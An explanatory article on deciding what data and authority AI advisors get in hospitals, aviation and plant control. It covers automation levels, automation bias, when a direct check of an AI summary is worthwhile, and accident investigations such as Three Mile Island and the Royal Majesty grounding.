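# Authority and information access for AI advisors in aviation, control rooms and medicine

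## What an AI advisor may see and what it may do

An AI advisor is a computer system that gives information or recommendations to a person with operational responsibility, such as a pilot, a control-room operator or a nurse. Some may also carry out certain actions themselves. Whoever puts an advisor into service has to decide what data it may read and what it may do without prior approval. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have graded automation since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for AI advisors comes from that work.

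An invented case illustrates most of those terms. A woman of 74 is on a surgical ward two days after a hip operation, and a pump gives her morphine at 2 milligrams an hour. The ward has an AI advisor built on a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and answers in text. The hospital could set up the advisor to summarise, so that it reads yesterday's notes and drafts a page for the nurse starting the morning shift. If the hospital set it up to recommend, the advisor would read live vital signs, detect that the patient's breathing has slowed from 16 to 10 breaths a minute, and propose lowering the rate to 1 milligram an hour. The nurse would then decide and reset the pump by hand. The hospital could also let the advisor act unless stopped. It would read the same vital signs and announce the same change, but would reset the pump itself after ten minutes if the nurse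 had not objected.

The model could be identical in every version. Only the connections and the permissions differ.

### Access, authority and write access

Information access means which live and stored data the advisor may read, how recent the data are and how long it may keep them. An advisor that has only yesterday's notes cannot detect that a patient's breathing slowed this morning. One that must discard each reading after a minute can report that the rate is now 10 breaths per minute, but not that it was 16 at midnight.

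Authority means what the advisor may do without a person's prior consent. The advisors that summarise and recommend have none. The one that acts unless stopped has some, because the dose changes if the nurse says nothing. Some aviation writing uses the word more narrowly. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), an American study of air traffic control, reserves "authority" for functions that the operator cannot override, such as the Airbus A320's protection against manoeuvres outside its safe limits, which pilots can defeat only by switching off certain flight computers. In that sense the ward advisor would have no authority, since the nurse can always stop it.

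Write access is the technical ability to change a control, an order or a record. It is easily confused with authority, which is permission to make the change. For example, a hospital may forbid its advisor to change an infusion pump's settings but run the advisor under an account that can change them, perhaps because the same account retrieves the pump's readings.

| What the advisor does | Information access | Authority | Write access |
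|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises yesterday's notes | Stored notes | None | None |
| Recommends a dose | Live vital signs | None | None |
| Recommends a dose, from an account that can program the pump | Live vital signs | None | Pump |
| Changes the dose unless the nurse objects | Live vital signs | Dose changes, after a ten-minute wait | Pump |
| Lowers the dose every six hours on a fixed schedule | Clock and current dose | The scheduled reductions | Pump |

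Each row from the second to the fourth differs from the row above it in only one of the three columns. The bottom row combines very little information with the power to act. An advisor can also have authority without write access. For example, if the pump's network connection fails, the advisor still has permission to act but cannot use it.

Writers on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) have made similar distinctions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) holds an agent's model, tools and surroundings fixed and varies only the user's role, from an operator who directs each action to an observer who watches and steps in when something goes wrong. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, separates skill from authority and compares an AI agent to an employee who is able to do a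 job but still needs a signature first. In its scheme, technical ability limits how much autonomy the agent may be given, and a separate judgement of risk, reversibility and accountability sets the actual level, which may be far lower. The scheme also allows a modest system to act freely within a tight scope, as in the scheduled morphine reduction.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) makes a slightly different distinction, between autonomy, which is how much the system does without human involvement, and agency, which is what it can perceive and affect. Agency has five levels, ranging from working only with supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to making entries in official records that are hard to undo. A system can have much of one and little of the other. The paper's "Supertool" has powerful and often irreversible functions but runs each one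 only when a person triggers it, while its "Autonomous Monitor" works almost unattended but has read-only access.

Agency in this sense puts reading and writing on one scale, where a higher level normally includes the lower ones. That suits office software better than the ward, where the scheduled reduction would rank near the top because it controls the pump, even though it uses less information about the patient than the simplest summary. Safin and Balta add a point that matters on the ward, which is that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action and not on who approved it. A nurse can delete a draft note, but nobody can take back morphine that has already entered a vein. They also argue that the dimensions, though separate, should constrain each other in practice, since an agent that works alone gives people fewer chances to correct it and so should be able to read and change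 less.

### The ten levels of automation

The most widely cited scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how a person could operate a remote underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms with a computer's help. Sheridan and Verplank proposed a range of levels to counter the notion, popular at the time according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the short version of the scale that most later writers use and adds the morphine pump.

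| Level | What the computer does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Staff work out the dose themselves |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Lists stop, reduce, keep, raise and change drug |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Shows only stop and reduce |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends 1 milligram an hour |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Resets the pump when the nurse presses "approve" |
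| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Resets the pump after ten minutes unless the nurse objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Resets the pump and messages the nurse |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Resets the pump; the nurse learns of it by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | Resets the pump; a message goes out only if the software rates the change as important |
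| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Runs the pump and accepts no instructions |

An advisor at level 4 recommends an action. At level 5 it acts only with approval, and at level 6 it acts unless someone stops it. If an emergency in the next room calls the nurse away before a proposed dose change is answered, the dose stays the same at level 5 but changes at level 6. Authority, in the sense of acting without prior consent, therefore begins at level 6. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the machine acts without a chance for anyone to veto it, and these levels differ only in what the person is told afterwards.

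The summary does not fit any level on the scale. Level 1 comes closest, since the advisor proposes no dose, but level 1 means the advisor gives no help, and a nurse who starts a shift by reading the summary has been helped considerably.

Part of the trouble is that people later used the scale more broadly than it was meant to be used. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original 1978 table ran to three pages, with arrows between the human's functions and the computer's to show who asks for options, finds them, selects one, approves it, starts the action and informs the other. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", which on the ward is one change of dose. An advisor therefore has no level as a whole. The same system could sensibly have level 6 for lowering morphine, level 4 for raising it and level 1 for sending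 the patient home. The short version of the scale also weakened level 6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, whereas in the original the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Ten minutes is plenty for a nurse at the bedside but may be useless to one who is resuscitating another patient.

Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher level always means a more powerful machine. A machine that only gathers options may seem weaker than one that chooses among them, but it may hold the power if it filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were. On the ward, a level 3 advisor that never shows "change drug" has in effect ruled it out, though no one gave it the authority to do so.

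The scale spread despite this. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people took it, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* responds to the complaint that the scale gives designers no guidance by pointing out that the original paper was never intended to provide any. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, traces the levels for AI agents back through the standard levels of driving automation to the original ten. The European aviation regulator also has its own AI levels.

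### The four stages

The summary needs a scale for work that comes before any decision, and the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) supplied one. It judged that the ten levels apply best to choosing an action, and it proposed a separate scale for handling information, based on six features. An information system may filter data, distribute them to the people who need them, and transform them (for instance by turning two aircraft's positions and speeds into a time to contact). It may also attach confidence estimates, compare sensors to catch a faulty one, and interpret users' requests for information. Filters differ in how much they hide. Some software highlights the abnormal blood results in a list and leaves the rest in view, while other software shows only the abnormal ones.

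*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. "Degree of automation" is the usual term for how much of the work the machine does across all four stages.

In the ward case, the advisor that summarises works only at the first two stages. It picks passages out of yesterday's notes and works out which ones matter, and people decide and act. The advisor that recommends acquires and analyses live data and selects a dose at level 4, but the nurse sets the pump. The advisor that acts unless stopped acquires and analyses data in the same way, selects the dose at level 6 and carries out the change itself.

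On this view, a system that writes a summary can automate as much of the analysis as one that runs the pump. It has no authority over the dose but may influence it a great deal. Zheng and colleagues likewise allow that errors by systems that only advise can indirectly degrade people's decisions. Johnson and colleagues argue that the stages show how functions differ but leave out how people and machines depend on each other during the work. Parasuraman and colleagues were aware of this, since they started from the premise that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

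### Checks and errors

In a direct check, a person looks at the source itself instead of a summary. The source may be an instrument, a traffic display, the patient or a note in the chart. The nurse makes a direct check when he counts the woman's breaths or opens last night's blood result, but not when he asks the advisor whether it is sure. Direct checks take time and attention, so nobody can make all of them.

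Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of it, instead of looking for information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. Suppose yesterday evening's blood test showed that the woman's kidneys were failing, which lets the breakdown products of morphine build up in the body, but the summary leaves the result out. A nurse who reads the summary, never opens the result and lets the pump run on makes an omission error. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available evidence against it. Suppose the advisor attributes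 a fast heart rate to pain and recommends raising the dose to 3 milligrams an hour, although the woman is too drowsy to finish a sentence. A nurse who raises the dose makes a commission error. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measures omission errors by counting the prescribing errors that people fail to detect, and commission errors by counting the false alerts that they accept.

The condition that contrary evidence was available separates automation bias from bad luck. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* also includes this condition, describing commission errors as following wrong AI advice despite holding clinical information that contradicts it. If nothing on the ward could have shown the nurse that the advice was wrong, the fault lies with the advice.

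Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of the system's state and what it will do next. For the nurse, it includes the patient's breathing, the present dose and the fact that the pump will change it in six minutes unless he objects. It also includes knowing what the automation is and is not handling, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* counts losing track of this as part of losing situation awareness.

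Residual error is the share of cases in which the advisor makes a consequential mistake and the person checking its advice misses it. If the advisor makes such a mistake in a fraction *e* of cases, and the person catches a fraction *c* of those mistakes, the residual error is *e* × (1 − *c*). In a hypothetical example, an advisor makes a consequential mistake in 2 cases out of 100 and a nurse catches three in four of those mistakes, so the residual error is 1 case in 200. A better advisor lowers *e*, but it lowers the residual error only if *c* does not fall too far.

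### How a language model differs from an alarm

An oxygen alarm checks whether a reading is below a set limit, and an autopilot accepts a short list of commands. An engineer can list most of the ways either can fail and test for them, though the list is never complete. The National Research Council doubted that any analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach-control centre with a digger. A language-model advisor has no such list, because a nurse can ask it anything, including why the patient was confused at three in the morning. Its fluent replies read much the same whether they are true or false. *Black Box Warning* (2023), on the use of such models in infectious-disease medicine, notes that people easily overlook their confabulations (plausible but unfounded statements) because people tend to defer to automated aids. *Artificial intelligence,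 bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a machine-learning system given an input unlike its training data may carry on confidently when it ought to fail safely. Missing data can also be harder to notice, since a disconnected oxygen probe usually sets off its own alarm, but a model's summary may give no sign that it lacks the kidney result.

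## Theory of when a summary can replace a direct check

A nurse starting a shift can rely on the advisor's summary or open the chart and look. Looking takes time, and it pays off only if the summary is wrong, the nurse notices, and the mistake would have done harm. Four quantities turn that into a rule. Let *p* be the chance of a consequential error in the summary, *d* the chance that a check catches it, *L* the loss if it passes, and *c* the cost of checking, including any harm from the delay. A nurse who relies on the summary faces an expected loss of *pL*. A nurse who checks pays *c* and still faces *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, since some errors get past the check. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

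*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In these letters, the residual error defined earlier is *p*(1 − *d*).

### A routine case and a grave one

The example of the woman with the morphine pump can be worked through with invented figures. A check takes one minute of the nurse's time, which costs $1. The summary is wrong on any given point 2% of the time, and a check catches 80% of errors.

Suppose the summary mentions that the physiotherapist saw her yesterday. If that is false, someone spends ten minutes rebooking the visit, so *L* is $10. The expected saving from a check is 0.02 × 0.8 × $10, or 16 cents, which is too little to justify the nurse checking.

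Now suppose the summary says her kidneys are working normally. If that is wrong and the pump keeps running, assume 1 patient in 40 suffers harm that the hospital values at $500,000, which makes *L* $12,500. The check costs $1 and has an expected saving of 0.02 × 0.8 × $12,500, or $200, so the nurse should open the blood result every time. The check would cost more than it saves only if the summary were wrong about her kidneys less than once in 10,000 times.

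Real cases need a few corrections to the rule. The catch rate *d* is the product of the success rates of several steps. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE paper on failure-detection research, cites Curry and Gai's division of the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. If a nurse notices the odd kidney value 95% of the time, connects it with morphine 90% of the time and gets the dose changed 94% of the time, *d* is about 80%, though no single step looks weak. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also subtract a penalty for redoing the work after a check finds an error, and allow for the chance that the person gets it wrong the second time too.

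A check is also worth making only if it could change what the person does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave language models 74 scenarios in which they could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. In 32 of them, the best choice was to skip the test. In one of these, the test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it.

This matters most when the person has a safe alternative. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), on AI agents that act on stored information, proves that checking is then worthwhile only when the stakes are in a middle range. Suppose the nurse could pause the morphine and treat the pain another way, at a cost of $100, and that a check gives the right answer four times in five whether the summary is right or wrong. If the possible loss is below about $1,300, he would carry on even if the check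 contradicted the summary. Above about $19,700, he would pause even if the check confirmed it, because about 1 in 200 confirmed summaries would still be wrong. The kidney result, at $12,500, falls within this range. If the check is infallible, there is no upper limit, as long as the check costs less than the pause it might save.

### Why a better summary need not make a safer team

The table shows the residual error for four hypothetical pairs of advisor and checker.

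| Summaries with a consequential error | Share the person catches | Residual error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.2% |

If an advisor's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, uncaught errors should fall to a fifth, provided the person checking still catches the same share of them. If that person's catch rate drops from 80% to 10% over the same period, uncaught errors fall only from 1.0% to 0.9%. At the halfway point, shown in the second row, more errors go uncaught than at the start.

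Such a fall in *d* is plausible, because people miss rare things more often. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when a hundredth did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners show the same effect. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that mammogram readers missed cancers at 1% prevalence that readers found at 50% prevalence.

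But Wolfe's results are less alarming when misses are counted as a share of all images. That share was 3.5% in the first condition, 1.6% in the second and 0.3% in the third. From the first condition to the third, targets became fifty times rarer, while the miss rate only about quadrupled. On those figures, rarity alone reduces the benefit of a better advisor but doesn't cancel it. The team ends up less safe only if people stop looking, which participants in a search experiment cannot easily do.

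As *p* falls, a check is expected to save less, and under the decision rule a sensible person eventually stops checking. That is fine if the person's stake matches the patient's. Huang and colleagues study what happens when it does not. Suppose the nurse feels only a hundredth of the hospital's $12,500 loss. A $1 check is then worthwhile to him only until the advisor's error rate drops below 1%, while the hospital needs him to keep checking until it drops below 0.01%. Upgrading the advisor from 1.1% errors to 0.9% would then raise residual error from 0.22% to 0.9%, because the nurse would stop checking altogether. Such sudden switches are a general result in their model, and occur even when the worker is neither lazy nor biased.

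Paying people to stay alert also gets more expensive as errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same formula for residual error, with a catch rate that depends on effort the employer cannot see. It proves that if pay rises in proportion to correct answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. The minimum rises tenfold when errors fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Better-designed pay schemes that depend only on accuracy can slow this growth but cannot stop it. Nurses are not paid per correct answer, and most care about the patient for other reasons. But even a conscientious nurse with eight patients has other uses for the time spent on checks that almost never find an error.

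People may also misjudge how good the advisor is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models this error and finds that a more capable AI always helps a worker who rates it accurately. If the worker overrates the AI, he withdraws effort too fast, and over some range a better AI produces worse joint results. A worker who underrates the AI still benefits from improvements, but more slowly. Experience may not correct the mistake. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which supervisors can fail to learn whether the machine is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

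Whether a summary can replace a direct check also depends on the kind of error that remains in it. A reader can at least see a false statement and doubt it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that nothing in a legal draft shows what it leaves out, and concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. That goes a little far, since a reader who already knows the case will notice some gaps. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught a quarter to a third of omissions, about the same share as for plain errors. But rereading the summary is a poor way to find a missing kidney result, so the nurse has to open the blood results.

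### When the person and the advisor share a source

A direct check of a summary against its source can't catch errors in the source. If a porter swaps the labels on two blood samples, the chart shows another patient's healthy kidney results. The advisor summarises the chart faithfully, so the nurse who checks the summary against the chart finds that they agree.

So *p* should have two parts, one for errors in the summary and one for errors in the chart. Suppose the advisor misreports the chart in 1% of cases and the nurse catches 80% of those mistakes, while the chart itself is wrong in another 0.5%. The remaining error rate is 0.2% plus 0.5%, or 0.7%. Even if the nurse compared the summary with the chart perfectly, the 0.5% would remain. Only a check independent of the chart can reduce that part, such as taking a fresh sample or seeing whether the patient is unusually drowsy.

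Second opinions have the same problem. Two checkers who each catch 80% of errors let 4% through if their misses are independent, and up to 20% if they miss the same ones. Running the advisor twice is the extreme case, since *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes that self-verification cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. Human reviewers can also share a weakness. In an image-labelling study, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgements reduced most kinds of error, but not misses when only 10% of images held a target. In one version of that condition, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and a vote does not catch a target that most of the voters missed.

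### How much evidence would justify dropping a check

The kidney check is no longer worthwhile when the advisor's error rate falls below 1 in 10,000. A hospital can test for this by comparing the advisor's summaries with the truth. Suppose staff compare *n* summaries and find no errors. If the real error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher error rate, staff would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time.

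Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications, when *n* is above 30. A hundred clean cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 3%. To support a claim that the rate is under 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 clean cases. A ward that produces 30 summaries a day would take almost three years to collect them. One error in the run raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases.

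Those numbers rest on assumptions that hospitals can easily break:

- The cases are independent. Thirty summaries of the same patient, or a fault that strikes every summary on one bad night, count for much less than thirty cases.
- The error rate stays the same. A new version of the model, a new records system or a different mix of patients restarts the count.
- The past cases resemble the ones where staff will drop the check. A clean record on hip operations supports little about intensive care.
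- Someone would have noticed an error. If reviewers catch only a fraction *d* of errors, the bound becomes 3/(*dn*). At 80% the hospital needs 37,500 clean cases, and at 10% it needs 300,000.

Ordinary service records fail the last condition most often. "No reported problems in 30,000 uses" is weak evidence if nobody was looking.

Some statisticians have objected that the rule of three is too pessimistic for making decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a 95% upper bound can backfire when used in a later calculation, and that it is better to be "candid than conservative" by starting from what is already known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when several such bounds go into one estimate. The objection has merit here because the decision rule uses the expected error rate, not the worst plausible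 one. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, 10,000 clean cases would bring the expected rate down to about 1 in 10,000. But somebody has to defend that starting assumption. For a language model whose faults nobody can list in advance, the bound of 3/*n* is the safer basis for dropping a check that guards against death.

A hospital that stops checking summaries directly also stops collecting evidence about their accuracy. It can avoid this by continuing to check a random sample. Checking one summary in twenty takes 5% of the work of checking them all, but the hospital then needs 600,000 summaries to collect 30,000 checked ones.

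### Bainbridge's ironies

So far, the nurse has been free to check whenever checking is worthwhile. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at people whose jobs no longer allow this. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as refineries and power stations, with some examples from cockpits.

Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Both of these added duties are harder than they look. Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years watching may be clumsy when taking over. Knowledge of the plant fades too. The operator also needs to understand what the plant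 is doing now, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in seconds can act only on minimum information, and probably in an abnormal situation that demands more skill than usual.

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

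She considered another irony more serious. The company installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, and now asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She wrote that this gives the human monitor "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if the company chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should decide which results to accept.

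In the decision rule, such a person has a *d* close to zero or a *c* too large to bear. Responsibility does not change either number. Suppose the ward advisor covers eight patients and announces three changes per patient each hour across several drugs. If each change takes three minutes to check, every hour brings 72 minutes of checking. The nurse remains answerable for every dose but cannot check them all, even if he does nothing else. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that this capacity limit applies even to well-motivated reviewers, and that handing the checking to another AI only moves the problem, since someone accountable must then check that AI.

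Bainbridge's argument draws on scattered studies, and simulator experiments have since tested how people perform as automation takes over more of the work. The argument also applies better to some advisors than to others. A nurse can properly check a one-page summary against a ten-page chart, though slowly, but not a summary of 400 pages or a stream of dose changes each based on dozens of readings.

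She also proposed remedies, which are less well known than her complaints. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it can no longer be controlled. If people had to check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to make them by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if that made it somewhat less efficient. She called it an "ironic but sensible suggestion" to wire the main readings directly to the display and use software only for the detail. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might need the greatest investment in training.

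### Selective checking, planted errors and the cost of delay

One reply to Bainbridge is that people don't need to check everything. If a summary has twenty statements and three concern drug doses, a nurse can check those three in three minutes and leave the rest. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of work by Bastani and Cachon, makes the related point that an advisor with predictable weak spots is easier to oversee than a uniformly good one, because people know where to look.

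If the advisor picks the items to check by flagging its low-confidence statements, the check misses mistakes it made with high confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI flagging for American food benefits. When the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors and staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target. When staff also gave the unflagged cases ordinary review, 25 did. With 100% detection, 21 reached the target when staff reviewed only flagged cases and 27 when they reviewed both, so ordinary review of unflagged cases helped more than perfect flagging. Similarly, on a hospital ward, a fixed list of items to check, chosen by how much harm a mistake would cause, can catch errors the advisor doesn't flag.

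An advisor's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Employers can also keep reviewers alert by planting errors. In Yin and colleagues' scheme, the employer secretly replaces a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pays a bonus to reviewers who correct them. Reviewers' effort then depends on the size of the bonus and the share of planted errors, rather than on how rarely the AI fails. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* offers some experimental support for the general idea. It describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with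 feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. In a hospital, planted errors would also have to be kept from ever reaching a patient, which is easier in a training exercise than on a live ward.

Checking before acting is sometimes dangerous because of the delay. Suppose the woman's breathing drops to 4 breaths a minute and the advisor proposes stopping the pump. The pump should stop first and the nurse should check afterwards, because a false alarm would mean only a few minutes of unnecessary pain, while two minutes spent verifying a real one could be fatal. A proposal to raise the dose should be checked first, since a mistaken increase could seriously harm her and a short delay would only prolong her pain. Bainbridge accepted the case for acting first when failures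 develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, where she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) offer a way to settle less obvious cases by comparing the expected cost of misses and false alarms for the person and for the machine. In an invented example, a failure occurs in 1 shift out of 1,000 and missing it costs $1 million. The machine misses 1% of failures and shuts down needlessly in 2% of normal shifts. The operator misses 10% but shuts down needlessly in only 0.5%. If a needless shutdown costs $5,000, the machine's mistakes cost about $110 a shift and the operator's about $125, so the machine should have the authority. If a needless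 shutdown costs $10,000 and the error rates stay the same, the figures are about $210 and $150, so the operator should have it.

### What an extra data stream is worth

The same calculation applies to what the advisor may read. A new data stream is valuable only if it sometimes improves the advice, so its expected benefit is the chance that it does so times the resulting gain. This benefit has to be weighed against exposure, which is the chance that the data leak or go astray times the resulting harm.

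Suppose live kidney results would improve the advice for 1 patient in 100, with an average gain of $5,000. That is worth $50 per patient. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 100,000 and a leak would do $20,000 of harm, the expected harm is 20 cents per patient, so the advisor should have the results. Psychiatric notes from fifteen years ago might improve advice about morphine for only 1 patient in 100,000, which is worth 5 cents per patient if the average gain is the same. If a leak of those notes is equally likely but would do $100,000 of harm, the expected harm is $1, so the advisor should not have them. The risk of a leak lasts as long as the advisor keeps the data, so it may be right to let the advisor read a live stream but not store it.

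In computer security, the general policy is called the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, writing that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when something goes wrong. The paper's glossary distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. An advisor that only recommends doses needs to read data from the pump but not write to it. Write access would not improve the advice, so it doesn't justify even a small risk.

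Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended starting from no access and adding permissions one at a time. If an administrator forgets a permission, the program fails at some task and somebody soon complains. If access is open by default and the administrator forgets a prohibition, the mistake may never be noticed in ordinary use.

That reasoning is weaker when the user is a language model, which may leave out the kidney result without flagging the omission. Least privilege therefore requires someone to work out what the task needs, since the wrong grant can cause omissions or expose records unnecessarily. This is hard to do in advance when the nurse asks open-ended questions. A partial remedy is to have the summary state which records the advisor could not open, so the nurse can see where a direct check is still necessary.

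## Accident investigations involving automated displays and commands

Whether a person catches an error by checking directly depends on what they can look at and how much time they have. After a major accident, investigators often reconstruct both, sometimes second by second. The five cases here date from 1979 to 2019 and come from a nuclear plant, a cruise ship, a power grid and two kinds of aircraft system. None of the systems was a language model, and most were much simpler, so it is easier to tell what data each one had, what it showed people and what it could do without them.

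### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The water cooling the reactor grew hotter, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The cooling system lost more than a third of its water in the first 100 minutes.

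A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had shut, when it was stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission noted that the light had been added in response to an incident a year earlier, in which the valve had also stuck open.

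The operators could not inspect the valve, which was inside the sealed reactor building, but they had other evidence. Under one of their procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the pipe below the valve meant the valve was open. The recorded temperature reached 285°F, but they discounted it because one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time and readings near 200°F had come to seem normal. About ten minutes in, an alarm signalled high water in the sump on the building's floor, a clear sign of a leak. But more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

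Emergency pumps had started automatically two minutes into the accident and were adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had the authority to override the pumps, and they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute because their water gauge was rising and they had been trained never to let the system fill up completely. But the gauge measured the level in only one tank, and steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into that tank while the reactor itself was running dry. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

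A light driven by the valve's actual position is the single change most likely to have made a difference. A backup valve could stop the leak, and the operators shut it soon after someone on a conference call asked about it, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required such an indicator, as its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* records.

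Even an accurate light would have helped only if someone noticed it. For the first eight minutes, two other lights correctly showed that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed, and the operators missed both. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. The commission gave more weight to poor training and confusing procedures than to any piece of equipment.

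### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after departure, according to a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997). Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. This method does not account for drift, and wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship off course for more than 30 hours. If the drift was steady, it was only about half a mile an hour.

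The receiver detected the loss of signal at once. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes its four responses:

- It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in total.
- It displayed "DR" and "SOL" (for dead reckoning and for a missing satellite solution) on a screen about three inches high.
- It marked its position data as invalid.
- It closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm.

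Nobody had connected an alarm to the switch, and the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read the invalid mark. The autopilot therefore steered the ship along the planned track using increasingly inaccurate positions. The officers knew what the two abbreviations meant but testified that they had not seen them.

The ship also carried Loran-C, a separate system that finds a position from radio stations on land. It was working, and it showed the ship's true position after the grounding. It had sent its positions to the autopilot throughout, but the autopilot used only one receiver at a time. Officers expected the two systems to agree to within a mile near Bermuda and about 500 metres near the American coast. Four hours after the cable came loose, a comparison would have shown a gap of roughly two miles.

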